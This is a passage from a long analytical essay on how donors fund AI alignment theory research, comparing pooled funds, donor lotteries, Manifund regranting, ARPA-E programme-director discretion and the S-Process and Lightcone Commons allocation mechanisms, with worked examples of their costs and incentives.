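The conflict can affect research without anyone behaving badly. Researchers who hope for money from Anthropic's staff may avoid criticising Anthropic. The staff may also prefer work that assumes Anthropic's general approach can succeed, because many of them presumably joined believing it could. If their money dominated the field, theorists who think today's methods will fail on much more capable systems could struggle to find funding.

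Defenders reply that donors can no longer profit from shares they have put into a donor-advised fund. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who provide most of Coefficient's money, were early investors in Anthropic. Pollard reports that they moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. This removes only part of the conflict. Most employees will keep some shares of their own, and a charity that holds Anthropic stock has more to give away if the price rises. If it holds $10 million in shares and research it funded lowers the price by 10%, it has $1 million less to give away.

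A charity can largely remove that second problem by selling the shares as soon as it is allowed to. This also protects its grantees from a crash.

Another reply is that AI company staff understand the research better than most donors, and that much of it would go unfunded without their money. That seems right. A theorist who refused all money with ties to AI companies would have few large private funders left, since Jaan Tallinn, the founding donor of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, also invested early in Anthropic. This is a reason to accept the money, but it doesn't make the choice of projects more independent.

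The best remedy is probably to keep donors who own AI shares from choosing the projects. A donor can sell the shares, give the proceeds to grantmakers who own no AI stock, and let researchers publish without needing permission. OpenAI says its contribution to the Alignment Project works similarly. Funders without AI shares could also look first at the work that AI companies have least reason to like.

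### Pooled funds

Donors to a pooled fund let its managers decide which grants to make and when. If a public charity hosts the fund, the managers can also pay individuals. A donor can therefore recommend a grant from a donor-advised fund to the pooled fund, whose managers may then support an independent theorist. The managers must make that decision themselves, for the same reason that a fiscal sponsor must.

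The Long-Term Future Fund was for years the obvious pooled fund for this kind of work. It started in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and it makes grants of roughly $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals, independent researchers and new projects. Anyone can apply, and a small group of managers decides which applications to fund. In the fund's early years, the managers published long explanations of individual grants, including their doubts, so a donor could read a few and judge whether the managers thought clearly.

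The fund is weaker than it used to be. It has about one full-time employee and is going through a transition that may delay payments. A delayed grant may be little better than a rejection for a theorist who needs the money for rent. The fund has not published a payout report for a long time. By a rough estimate, it gives $3 million a year, which is less than it used to give and enough for 60 grants of $50,000. It has also put money into Lightcone Commons, so a donor should ask how much of a new gift the fund's own managers would allocate.

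JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at BlackRock, founded the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund in 2023 to fill funding gaps that can't wait for a slower funder. The fund takes money from several donors.

The fund has only about one full-time employee, so it can rarely study a new mathematical agenda in depth and probably relies heavily on what Zhang already knows and on advice from people he trusts. In mid-2026 it did not take general applications, which saves time but makes it unlikely to find an unknown theorist. By then it had raised $30 million in about three years but had not published how much of that it had distributed.

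Before giving to a pool, a donor can ask for a list of its last ten grants, the date of the most recent one, and the amount it has not yet spent. The list shows which school of thought the managers favour, and the date and balance show whether the pool would grant new money soon. Donors can also ask who else is about to give, because a large gift from Coefficient could make a small one unnecessary.

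### How a donor lottery works

Small donors who don't trust any pool's managers can hold a donor lottery and let the winner allocate everyone's money.

If 100 people each put $5,000 into a pool, each has a 1% chance of directing the whole $500,000. On average, each person directs $5,000, the same as they would by giving alone. The advantage is that the winner can justify researching grants more thoroughly, because the decision covers $500,000 instead of $5,000.

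If 50 hours of research would make a gift do 20% more good, and a donor values the time at $50 an hour, the research costs $2,500. The improvement is worth only $1,000 to someone giving $5,000, so the research is not worth doing alone, but it is worth $100,000 to the winner of a $500,000 pool. Before the draw, each $5,000 participant has a 1% chance of winning and can expect a net gain of $975 (1% of $97,500) for an average of half an hour's work. Even if research improved the gift by only 1%, the winner would gain $5,000, twice what the time cost.

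Donor lotteries matter most in a field where judgment takes a long time to acquire. Few donors would spend 100 hours, as Daniel Dewey did on MIRI's research, to decide where to give $5,000. A lottery winner could also pay several experts to read a proposal, or fund a whole project, such as Demski's work on trust between agents. A winner without time for any of this can still give the money to a pooled fund.

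A wealthy backstop donor can guarantee the size of the pool and take the remaining chance of winning, so organisers don't need to find exactly 100 people. If small donors put in $120,000, the backstop donor puts in $380,000 and has a 76% chance of directing the total. Someone who enters $5,000 still has a 1% chance. Organisers can use a public source of random numbers to pick the winner, so nobody has to trust them to run the draw fairly.

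Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's advisers on MIRI, organised an early lottery of this kind in 2016, with a pool of about $45,000. Adam Gleave, then a doctoral student working on AI, won a $100,000 lottery the following year. He gave most of the money to a group outside AI safety, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which studies how to produce food after a catastrophe such as a nuclear war. Giving What We Can later ran donor lotteries but seems to have stopped in 2025, so donors who want one now will probably have to arrange it themselves.

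### Objections to donor lotteries

Many people dislike the idea that a stranger with different views might direct their money. On average they lose nothing, because their chance of directing other people's money makes up for that risk. Suppose 60 of the 100 donors favour alignment theory and 40 favour model evaluations. If they give separately, theory gets $300,000. In the lottery, it has a 60% chance of getting $500,000, which is also $300,000 on average.

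But a small theory group that depends on those 60 donors now has a 40% chance of getting nothing from them. This variation in funding is harmless when the pool is tiny compared with other funding for the same work, as $500,000 would be for AI safety as a whole, but it could be serious for an agenda that employs three people.

The calculation also assumes that a bad choice only wastes money. A donor who wants to fund something dangerous may be unable to do much with $5,000 but could do damage with $500,000. The organiser, or the charity that holds the pool, should be able to refuse a harmful grant. A winner might also skip the research into where to give, in which case the lottery would only have added risk. Organisers could ask winners to publish their reasons, though that might discourage people who value their privacy.

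The arithmetic also leaves out what the other ninety-nine donors might have learned. They have no reason to study the field that year, and some might have become good grantmakers by making small mistakes with their own money.

The lottery is of little use to someone who already has a lot to give. With the figures above, 50 hours of research is worthwhile for any gift of more than $12,500. An Anthropic employee with $1 million in a donor-advised fund can therefore justify that research without winning the lottery, but could help smaller donors by acting as its backstop.

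## Regranting: giving budgets to individual experts

In regranting, a funder chooses individual experts, rather than selecting someone at random as a donor lottery does, and gives each a budget to spend largely on their own judgment. Most regrantors have other jobs in the field. A donor who can't judge alignment theory may still know whose judgment to trust, and a regrantor can back an idea before anyone has written a paper about it. The danger is that one person's blind spots or friendships can decide a grant.

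### From budget to bank account

Manifund has run an AI safety regranting programme every year since 2023. The process goes roughly like this:

1. Manifund invites regrantors. Manifund (2025) looks for good taste in people and projects, at least five hours a month to spend on grants, and knowledge of places that other funders don't cover. It mostly avoids people who already have easy access to grant money.
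2. Donors give to the programme as a whole or to particular regrantors. Manifund asks for an extra 5% towards its own costs.
3. Regrantors look for projects among their colleagues and students, or among the proposals that anyone can post on Manifund's site. They can offer money to someone who hasn't applied.
4. The regrantor recommends an amount and publishes the reasons.
5. Manifund checks that the grant is legal and fits its charitable mission, but not whether the research is good. It then gets an agreement signed and pays, within a week if necessary.
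6. Regrantors whose grants look promising may get more money.

As with a pooled fund, a donor can give from a donor-advised fund, and the regrantor can still support a theorist who has no employer. In 2026 Manifund also began inviting people to become regrantors of their own money if they have at least $50,000 to give. It hopes to attract AI company staff, who include many of its best past regrantors.

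The Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, ran the first large regranting programme in 2022. According to *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022), regrantors had six months to spend their budgets, and staff screened their recommendations mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and compliance with tax rules. The fund paid regrantors for their work, and the amount depended partly on whether it later supported the projects they had started. It kept their names private, which protected them from flattery but made favouritism harder to spot.

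FTX collapsed in November 2022, weeks after the trial was due to end. The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* describes grantees who had no money or feared they would have to return their grants. The collapse is a reason to ask whether a host already holds the money it promises, though it is not evidence about how well the regrantors chose.

| Programme | Regrantors | Budget for each | Total |
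|---|---|---|---|
| Future Fund, 2022 | 21 at first, later over 100 | Typically $250,000 to a few million dollars | About $31 million granted by mid-June |
| Manifund, 2023 | 14 | $50,000 to $400,000 | About $1.9 million in budgets |
| Manifund, 2025 | 13 | $100,000 or more | About $2 million granted |
| Manifund, 2026 (plan) | 10 to 35 | $50,000 to $200,000 at the start | $2 million to $5 million |

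Manifund publishes every grant, and its *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants to 201 projects since 2023, worth $5.1 million. Of these, 146 came from the 2025 round, which ran until June 2026. About half of those were for $5,000 or less, often to cover travel or a few weeks of work, while three organisations received about a third of the money.

Even on a generous count, only about $177,000, or 9% of the round, went to alignment theory, spread across seven projects in or near the field. That total includes $40,000 for Thane Ruthenis's work on world-models, one of the proposals in FutureSearch's forecasts, and $80,000 for research on how AI systems might coordinate by predicting each other without communicating.

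If the 13 regrantors each spent five hours a month on the job, they gave away about $2,000 per hour of work. A Coefficient grantmaker responsible for $23 million a year handles about $12,000 per hour. Regranting can therefore give grants more attention per dollar, which evaluating unfamiliar theory requires, but only because busy people do the work unpaid.

### How Timaeus got its start

Manifund's best-known grant went to a theory project. In August 2023, Jesse Hoogland and his colleagues sought funding for six months of work to test an idea called developmental interpretability. They suspected that structure inside a neural network forms in distinct stages during training, and that singular learning theory could help find those stages. Four regrantors gave them $143,200.

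Most of the money came from Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who had mentored Hoogland in a training programme called MATS. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Manifund's Jesse Richardson (2025) considers this regranting at its best, because the donors benefited from Hubinger's private knowledge of Hoogland. Richardson also liked the detailed plan and its modest goal of finding out whether the approach was worth pursuing. He admitted he was not well placed to judge the research himself.

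Timaeus launched in October 2023 and announced that it could use another $500,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave it $455,000 that autumn. The following year, in *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, Timaeus asked for enough money to extend its reserves from six months to about a year. Coefficient Giving made two grants in 2025, of $2 million and $1.5 million. In June 2026 Timaeus merged into Resolution, which announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient the next month. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) reports that this was Coefficient's largest grant yet for technical AI safety.

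Hoogland says the first grant let the team start months earlier, and he is fairly sure that the regrantors' published reasons for funding the team helped it raise money later. Grantees have an incentive to praise their first backers, but it is plausible that Hubinger's involvement would have reassured a larger fund.

### Testing the 53-fold return

Manifund (2026) estimates what the regrantors would have earned if Timaeus had been a startup. It credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, which is 53 times the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023. At that multiple, the regrantors' $143,200 would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund reports as its total regranting budget to date.

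The calculation treats each year's donations as one investment round and assumes the project sells the same share of itself in every round. For example, if Timaeus sold a fifth of itself each time, raising 53 times as much would mean investors valued it 53 times as highly.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Return | Value of the $143,200 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53 times | $7.6 million |
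| Timaeus gets four-sevenths of the credit | 152 times | $21.8 million |
| Timaeus gets 5% of the credit | 13 times | $1.9 million |
| Only the unconditional $108 million counts | 36 times | $5.2 million |
| New investors take a fifth of the project in 2024, 2025 and 2026 | 27 times | $3.9 million |
| There was an 80% chance that it would all have happened anyway | 11 times | $1.5 million |

The 20% is a guess. It could be too low, since four of the seven founders named by Resolution came from Timaeus. But if Coefficient was mainly backing Geoffrey Irving, who came from the UK AI Security Institute, the right share could be much smaller. If the share is below about 14%, this grant no longer covers the cost of the whole programme.

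The calculation omits dilution. When a startup sells new shares, the early investors own a smaller part of it. Three rounds that each sold a fifth of the company would leave them with 51% of their original share (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), so the return would be 27-fold even if the rest of the calculation were right.

A more basic problem is that later funding doesn't measure the value of research. A company's share price reflects what many competing investors expect it to earn, but Coefficient alone decided how much Resolution should get, before Resolution had produced any research. The $160 million is for researchers to spend, so for now it is a cost. Resolution's founders write that all of their research bets could fail.

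Manifund also chose this example after seeing how it turned out, and one success isn't enough to tell whether the regrantors were skilful or lucky. If any small AI safety project had a 1 in 200 chance of growing this large, a programme that picked 201 of them at random would have a 63% chance of at least one success like Timaeus. Manifund is still right to compare its best grant with the cost of all the others, since hits-based giving is supposed to work that way.

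Other funders might also have supported Timaeus. Richardson thinks it would probably have won its later grants without Manifund, in which case the regrantors mainly gave it a few months' head start. If both the dilution and the 80% chance in the table are right, the return is about fivefold. That would still be a very good grant, but the return would fall far short of the programme's cost.

### The grants that fitted badly

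Richardson also picked three regrants that he thought were a poor use of the programme:

- Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 to Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, for a new benchmark. The proposal was confidential and Epoch already had large funders. Richardson also worried that the benchmark could help companies train more capable models.
- Dan Hendrycks gave $250,000 to a publishing platform run by the Center for AI Safety, which he directs. Donors who admired the centre could have given to it directly.
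- Adam Gleave gave $100,000 to SaferAI, a policy group in France, which Richardson feared was growing faster than its leaders could manage.

Hendrycks objected that the platform had launched only two weeks earlier and that an older grant of his would have been a fairer example. Gleave defended his choice, partly because SaferAI couldn't take money from Open Philanthropy. Manifund's Austin Chen added that none of these was necessarily a bad grant. He noticed that they tended to be large and made by one very busy regrantor to an established organisation.

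The three total $550,000, about 11% of all the money Manifund's regrantors have given. Manifund still seems to make large grants. Forethought, a research group, received $365,000 in the 2025 round, though five regrantors contributed to it.

Other funders could have provided the money in these examples. Manifund has published much less about regrants whose research failed, though there must be some. For its 2026 appeal, Manifund (2026) asked an AI model to rank its regrants and presented six of the top eight, including grants to the newsletter ChinaTalk and to Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming. Timaeus is the only one of the six that does alignment theory.

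A fair evaluation would cover all 201 projects. Two independent experts could read what each project produced, judge whether it was worth the money, and note any harm it did. The experts should not know which regrantor chose the project or how much money it raised later. The evaluator would also need to ask grantees what they would have done without the grant, and follow similar projects that regrantors passed over, which is possible because Manifund's proposals are public. At three hours per expert per project, the reading would take about 1,200 hours. Even at $100 an hour, it would cost just over 2% of what the regrantors have given away.

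### Overruling the reviewers at ARPA-E

Better evidence on individual discretion comes from ARPA-E, the US energy research agency. Outside experts score every full proposal, but a programme director then recommends which ones to fund, and the agency's head nearly always agrees. In *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), the National Academies considered this discretion one of the conditions that could help the agency succeed.

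Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, compared the directors' choices with those that review scores alone would have produced. They used 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, with an average of three reviews each. If a programme funded nine projects, they called any funded project outside the nine with the best average scores "promoted".

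Of 165 completed projects, 55% were promoted. Choosing at random would have given about 69%, so the directors did not ignore the scores. An extra point on the five-point scale raised a proposal's chance of funding by 19 percentage points, compared with 47 under a strict ranking. Directors favored proposals that at least one reviewer rated highly, and a low score from another reviewer didn't seem to deter them.

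On average, promoted projects did about as well as the others at producing publications, patent applications and commercial progress such as private investment. But the study was too small to rule out a sizeable gap. Its results are compatible with promoted projects being anywhere from 20 percentage points less likely to 9 points more likely to produce a publication. Projects whose lowest score would have ruled them out were 14 points less likely to lead to a patent application, though with 15 comparisons this could be chance.

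Goldstein and Kearney could not observe how the high-scoring proposals that directors rejected would have turned out, so they can't say whether the directors chose better than the reviewers. They followed projects for at most six years, while ARPA-E aims to change the energy system over decades. Kearney discloses that he invests for a firm that backs some ARPA-E companies.

Wang's study of rejected machine learning papers found no benefit in favouring papers with one strong supporter. But Wang's rule didn't take the supporter's reasons into account, whereas a programme director can read and judge them. The directors also told Goldstein and Kearney that they chose a mix of technical approaches so that a programme could survive one failure. Someone funding rival schools of alignment theory could do the same, but a reviewer who sees only six proposals can't.

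ARPA-E is only partly comparable to Manifund. Its directors are technical experts hired for three-year terms, and they have several reviews and the applicant's reply when they decide. A Manifund regrantor has a few hours a month and often no reviews. Progress is also easier to measure in batteries than in agent foundations. The study therefore supports letting a well-informed person overrule a panel, but it did not test funding without a panel. A donor could copy ARPA-E more closely by paying for two outside reviews of any regrant above, say, $50,000 and letting the regrantor ignore them.

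### Conflicts, closed networks and careless grants

Regrantors often know the people they fund. Hubinger's history with Hoogland gave him useful information but also a conflict of interest, and any rule that removed the conflict would also lose the information. ARPA-E requires a director with a conflict to hand the proposal to a colleague. Manifund allows such grants but publishes them, and some regrantors disclose their ties in their comments.

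In 2023 an anonymous commenter objected that Manifund had given a $50,000 budget to Rachel Weinberg, who was its founder's partner and had little experience. Chen replied in the discussion under Manifund's launch announcement that she worked on the website, that both of them needed to make grants to build a good product, and that people should judge her by her grants. Weinberg became one of the four backers of Timaeus, which counts in her favour but doesn't address the complaint about how Manifund chose her.

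A second regrantor's money offers some protection, and Richardson treats several backers as extra evidence that a project is good. For Timaeus, that evidence is weaker than it looks because, according to Manifund, Weinberg and Ryan Kidd added money because of Hubinger's endorsement. Having several potential backers can also delay funding. Chen remembers regrantors who all thought Timaeus was obviously good but waited for someone else to spend their budget on it.

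Regranting also favours people who already know a regrantor. Manifund (2026) listed 34 people it would like as regrantors, many of them former regrantors, grantees or staff of well-known AI safety groups. It listed only one person under the heading for people with interesting networks. Manifund acknowledges this gap, and its open site helps. Neuronpedia, now a widely used tool for studying neural networks, began with a $2,500 proposal there. But a stranger with a difficult mathematical idea still needs a regrantor willing to read it.

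Regrantors also vary in how thoroughly they investigate grants. A long investigation would be a waste of time for a $2,000 travel grant. Even larger grants can be based on second-hand opinion. Joel Becker, for example, gave $150,000 to a young research group in Sydney and wrote that his colleagues had heavily influenced his view. Many donors would be happy with this if they knew about it.

Harmful projects are more worrying, because only one regrantor has to misjudge a project for it to be funded. If each of 13 regrantors independently had a 5% chance of mistaking a particular harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one of them would fund it is 49%. A committee that required a majority would almost never fund it. The host should therefore be able to veto a grant because of its possible harm, as the Future Fund could, which means reviewing grants for more than legality.

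### Whether grantmakers can learn

In 2025 the head of an advocacy group that several AI safety funders had turned down criticized how such funders choose grants. The critic looked up the AI safety grantmakers at five of the largest funders and found none who had made grants at a traditional foundation. Nearly all had come up through effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. The critic thought they relied on intuition and should publish written criteria, score each application against them, and explain any exception.

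Written criteria would help applicants, and experienced foundation staff would probably be better than regrantors at checking budgets and management. Neither would help as much in deciding whether a theory is promising. NIH reviewers have detailed criteria and a numerical scale and still disagree, and ARPA-E's directors departed from the scores about half the time with no clear loss. An outsider may learn more from a regrantor's published paragraph of reasons than from a score of 7 out of 10.

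The critic's point about feedback was stronger. If grantmakers never learn which grants reduced the risk, years of experience may make them more confident without making them better at choosing grants.

Manifund gives more money to regrantors who made good calls in the past, but it judges those calls largely by whether the project later attracted bigger funders, above all Coefficient. A regrantor who wants a larger budget therefore has an incentive to predict what Coefficient will like. Regrantors would stop funding theory that Coefficient would never fund, although this is where their independence could matter most. To avoid this, regrantors could write down what they expect a project to show within a year, and Manifund could base top-ups partly on whether those predictions come true.

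### A newcomer's first $100,000

When donors ask why they should trust part-time amateurs over professionals, Manifund replies that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000. This can be true even if regrantors aren't better grantmakers, because a professional with a large budget makes the best grants first and eventually reaches ones that are barely worth making. A new regrantor may know of two or three excellent projects that the professional has never heard of.

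Becker, for example, was not a well-known grantmaker in 2023, when he met Rob Long, a philosopher who was unsure whether to ask an AI company for help with research on AI consciousness. Becker paid him $7,200 for five weeks of work. Long later founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and carried out welfare evaluations of one of Anthropic's models.

The argument holds for small budgets but weakens as they grow. A regrantor with $100,000 can fund the few people they know best, but with $1 million they may have to work like professional grantmakers, with less time. The argument also fails when regrantors back organisations that every large funder already knows. A donor who accepts it should prefer ten new regrantors with $50,000 each to one star regrantor with $500,000, though Manifund would then have to find ten people with good judgment.

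Working theorists are the natural regrantors in alignment theory because they hear about half-finished ideas long before any foundation does. Resolution has a small regranting budget and plans to spend some of it on outside alignment research. Its researchers can judge that work better than almost anyone, but they will have their own views about which approaches deserve funding, and the money comes from Coefficient.

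A donor can learn what a regrantor believes by reading their explanations of past grants. *Why I funded PIBBSS*, for example, defends a $25,000 grant for "blue sky" research that probably won't pay off but could be critical if easier approaches to alignment fail. Depending on whether they agree, donors can add to that regrantor's budget or nominate a different regrantor.

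## Combining several evaluators: the S-Process and Lightcone Commons

Regranting exposes donors to one person's blind spots, while a panel that averages its members' scores can reject a project that only one member strongly supports. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes Jaan Tallinn's money, uses the S-Process to avoid both problems. Several evaluators, called recommenders, each say how they would spend the money, and software combines their plans without averaging them. Lightcone Commons, which opened in July 2026, offers a similar method to anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year.

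### Taking turns instead of averaging

Each recommender draws a marginal value curve for every project they might fund, showing how much good the next dollar would do given what the project already has. To draw it, they set the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how quickly the value falls in between.

According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), the software then allocates the recommenders' money in turns. On each turn, it gives some of one recommender's money to the project where that person thinks it would do the most good, taking into account what the others have already given. The recommenders look at the result, vote on what to discuss, and redraw their curves if they change their minds.

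The funder draws the same kind of curve for each recommender, showing how much good the next dollar would do if that recommender allocated it. This lets the funder assign most of the money to a favourite recommender, but not all of it. The funder can also adjust the final grants or fund something the process rejected.

Suppose a funder gives three recommenders $100,000 each. The table shows how much they value each dollar of a project's first $100,000 and each dollar of its second $100,000.

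| Recommender | Theory project | Evaluation group | Training course |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, then 3 | 4, then 2 | 3, then 1 |
| B | 1, then 0 | 7, then 6 | 6, then 4 |
| C | 1, then 0 | 6, then 4 | 7, then 5 |
| Average | 3.7, then 1 | 5.7, then 4 | 5.3, then 3.3 |

If the funder follows the averages, the evaluation group gets $200,000, the training course gets $100,000 and the theory project gets nothing. In the S-Process, A's money goes to the theory project, B's to the evaluation group and C's to the course. If B had also valued the theory project at 9, A and B would each have paid $50,000 toward it and had $50,000 left for other projects.

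The Survival and Flourishing Fund says it designed the process to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about. This suits hits-based giving, but it also favours projects that one recommender has overrated. If twelve people judge a project and make independent errors, the most favourable estimate will be too high by an average of 1.6 standard deviations of error. Wang found no benefit from one strong supporter, but an S-Process recommender has to give up other projects to fund a favourite, so their enthusiasm is probably better evidence than a high score from a reviewer who gives up nothing.

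### Who funded theory in 2025

The 2025 round had twelve recommenders, with six on the Main Track and three each on the Freedom and Fairness tracks. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.33 million in recommendations. It also includes a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated participant whose curves are the average of the other recommenders' curves.

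PIBBSS, a research organisation that draws on the study of natural intelligence, was recommended for just over $1 million. All but $12,000 of this came from the Freedom Track, and none came from the simulated average. The published figures don't show how many of the three Freedom recommenders wanted to fund it.

The pattern was different for groups that work mainly on alignment theory. The next table adds up the recommendations for seven of them: Timaeus, the Agent Foundations Field Network, Vanessa Kosoy's laboratory CORAL, and the research of Sam Eisenstat, John Wentworth, David Lorell and James Payor.

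| Source of the recommendation | All projects | Seven theory groups | Theory's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $14.97M | $0.71M | 4.8% |
| Freedom Track | $13.99M | $0.89M | 6.3% |
| Fairness Track | $1.80M | $0 | 0% |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | $3.58M | $0.34M | 9.6% |

The simulated average put a larger share of its money into these groups than any track did. This weakens the argument that theory needs a process that protects lone enthusiasts. These groups seem to have had moderate support from several people, which an average can reflect. The comparison is rough, because the simulated average allocated money alongside the real recommenders and may have skipped projects, including PIBBSS, that they had already funded. Still, it suggests that the choice of recommenders can matter as much as the method for combining their views. Two of the six on the Main Track, Nate Soares and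 Malo Bourgon, lead MIRI and presumably already knew agent foundations well.

The funder's trust in the recommenders matters even more. Before the round, the fund expected the Freedom and Fairness Tracks to recommend $2 million to $4 million each. The three Freedom recommenders ended up with about $14 million and the three Fairness recommenders with $1.8 million. A theory project will still get nothing if the funder doesn't trust its only supporter.

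### Splitting the bill on Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the discussion forum LessWrong, helped develop the S-Process software and ran a faster round in 2023. According to its *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, that round had about five evaluators and a form that took one to two hours to fill in. Applicants submitted about 600 requests totaling roughly $150 million, and the evaluators recommended $9.62 million.

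Many funders can use the new platform at once. As Lightcone Commons explained at its launch, each evaluator writes a funding order, listing where the first dollar should go, then the next, and so on. Funders can write their own order for projects or for evaluators. A funder might send money through Alice until her next recommendation looks no better than Bob's first, and then send money through both. Evaluators don't need to know their budget in advance.

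When two funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets for the round. Suppose one funder has $10 million and would give a theory project up to $100,000, while another has $5 million and would give it up to $150,000.

| | Funder with $10 million | Funder with $5 million | Project receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $100,000 | $66,667 | $33,333 | $100,000 |
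| Next $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Total | $66,667 | $83,333 | $150,000 |
| With 5% fees | $70,000 | $87,500 | |

The smaller funder pays more because it wants the project to have more money. Fees come on top of the grant. Lightcone Commons charges 3%, and evaluators get 2% of the money that goes through them, with discounts for funders who give large amounts. This is about what Manifund charges and no more than fiscal sponsors commonly keep. In return, the platform checks recipients, sends the money and can act as fiscal sponsor for a theorist without an employer. Sending grants to Russia or India is nearly impossible, though one Indian researcher has suggested using research contracts instead.

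Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, estimates that a funder needs two or three hours for a round if they bring an evaluator they already trust, about ten if they choose among unfamiliar evaluators, and about 50 if they choose projects directly.

Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. By 1 November, Manifund's bulletin listed a forecast of $45 million. The funders have since decided their grants, and Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* links to a report on what they funded. It is far too early to tell whether any of the research will succeed.

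Specialised funds can also use the platform. Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* invites applications to a themed fund sponsored by the nonprofit Ought, and those applications also enter the main round. Harms (2026), in *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, plans to use the platform to make small grants from a fund for research on AI systems that let people correct them. Harms has also given $75,000 in prizes for finished work, including $14,000 to Rubi Hudson for a method of constructing goals that allow changes. Prizes let a donor judge a result instead of a plan, but they don't give theorists an income while they do the work.

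### The waiting game

Lightcone Commons points out that charitable funders would rather give last, because if someone else pays for a project they all like, each funder can spend its own money on something only it cares about. Startup investors, by contrast, want to invest early because shares are cheap then.

Suppose a theorist needs $60,000, and two funders each think the project is worth $100,000 of their own giving. If one funder pays the full amount, it gains $40,000 in value and the other gains $100,000, so each would prefer the other to pay. If both wait too long, the theorist takes another job and neither gains anything. If one pays $40,000 and the other pays $20,000, they gain $60,000 and $80,000, which is better for both than losing the project.

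The platform makes this kind of deal easier because every funder can see how the bill would change before committing. If one funder changes a budget or a funding order, the others can respond, and the round closes only when everyone approves. Funders then have two months to pay, and Lightcone Commons permanently bars any who don't.

Jaan Tallinn's pledge to the first round shows another way to discourage waiting. He offered $10 million on condition that others gave $10 million too. The other tentative pledges came to about $14.3 million, including about $5 million from Dustin Moskovitz. Without Moskovitz they would have fallen below $10 million, so his decision to join also affected whether Tallinn's condition was met.

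But funders can still gain by holding back. In the earlier example, the smaller funder could leave the theory project out of its funding order, let the larger one pay the first $100,000, and then send $50,000 privately. The project would still get $150,000, and the smaller funder would save $33,333 plus fees. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who has been an S-Process recommender four times, admits in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that people can game the system, but says they can't do it without being obvious. That may be true of a small group that meets every year, but among dozens of new funders it would be hard to tell a strategic omission from an honest lack of interest.

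Coefficient Giving, the largest potential funder, is also mostly outside the platform. Moskovitz is taking part, but Coefficient was not among the first round's listed funders. Another funder who thinks Coefficient will eventually support a project still has a reason to wait.

### Repaying whoever goes first

Theorists may also need money before the next round closes. Lightcone Commons lets funders give budgets to "direct grantors", who can pay a project straight away and get the money back later. If a grantor gives a theorist $40,000 in November and the next round allocates $150,000 to the project, the grantor gets the $40,000 back and the theorist gets the other $110,000. The round's funders pay the same $150,000 they would have paid without the early grant. If the round allocates only $25,000, the grantor gets that back and loses the other $15,000.

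Early funders therefore pay only for projects that the round doesn't fund. Repayment also lets them make more grants from a small budget. If a grantor gets back 80% of what they give each time and keeps regranting it, $100,000 eventually pays for $500,000 of early grants (100,000 ÷ 0.2). With 50% repaid, it pays for $200,000.

This makes it expensive for direct grantors to support a theory that later evaluators won't value. Like Manifund's regrantors, they do best by predicting other people's choices. Funders can reduce this problem by partly repaying grants that narrowly missed the cutoff. A donor who wants very unusual theory should probably tell the grantor not to worry about repayment.

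The Survival and Flourishing Fund has done something similar for years with speculation grants. Individuals called speculators make quick grants, which the fund deducts from the amount the S-Process later recommends. If a speculator has already given more than the final recommendation, the project keeps the larger amount. The fund then adjusts speculators' budgets through what it calls "impact futures".

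In 2025 speculators had already paid about $6.7 million to projects on the final list, and only $590,000 of it, or 9%, exceeded the recommendations. This figure makes speculators look like better predictors than they were. All of the excess went to seven organisations that still received a recommendation, so the figure seems to leave out speculation grants to projects that the recommenders rejected completely. Speculators also helped decide which applications the recommenders would consider, since an application normally needed a speculator's approval to be guaranteed a place in the round. Lightcone Commons has dropped this filter.

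It has also dropped the special treatment of matching pledges, under which the funder pays only if the project raises money elsewhere. In 2025 these pledges made up 28% of the recommended money, including nearly all of the money recommended for PIBBSS. Projects that accepted them got a boost in the software. Matching can bring in new donors, but it often matches money that a project would have raised anyway.

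### Nine minutes per application

Mowshowitz and his fellow recommenders had over 200 applications in the fund's 2026 round, even after the initial filter. The fund suggests that recommenders spend about 30 hours on a round, or about nine minutes per application if they did nothing else. Mowshowitz has regularly spent more than 30 hours, sometimes several times more, and already knew many of the applicants, but he still felt short of time. He writes that nobody could keep track of so many applications and that the process was "clearly breaking down".

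If the twelve recommenders in 2025 had each spent 30 hours, they would have allocated about $95,000 per hour. At 90 hours each, the figure would still be $32,000, compared with roughly $12,000 for a Coefficient grantmaker and $2,000 for Manifund's regrantors. Recommenders can quickly assess a project they have followed for years, but they are unlikely to read a new mathematical agenda carefully.

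Lightcone Commons tries to fix this by letting evaluators ignore applications outside their expertise, which Mowshowitz plans to do. Evaluators then have more time per project, but a theory application may depend on the one or two people who feel able to judge it. Lightcone Commons asks new evaluators for at least 40 to 50 hours of initial work and 20 to 30 hours in each later round.

Staff also screen every application first and give it ratings from one to five stars and a score from software that detects AI-written text. One commenter on the launch announcement asked whether the staff's criteria would end up directing the money. They might, because a busy evaluator is unlikely to open a one-star application about an unfamiliar theory. Showing the ratings only after an evaluator has read the application would reduce this influence, but evaluators could then no longer use the ratings to choose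 what to read.

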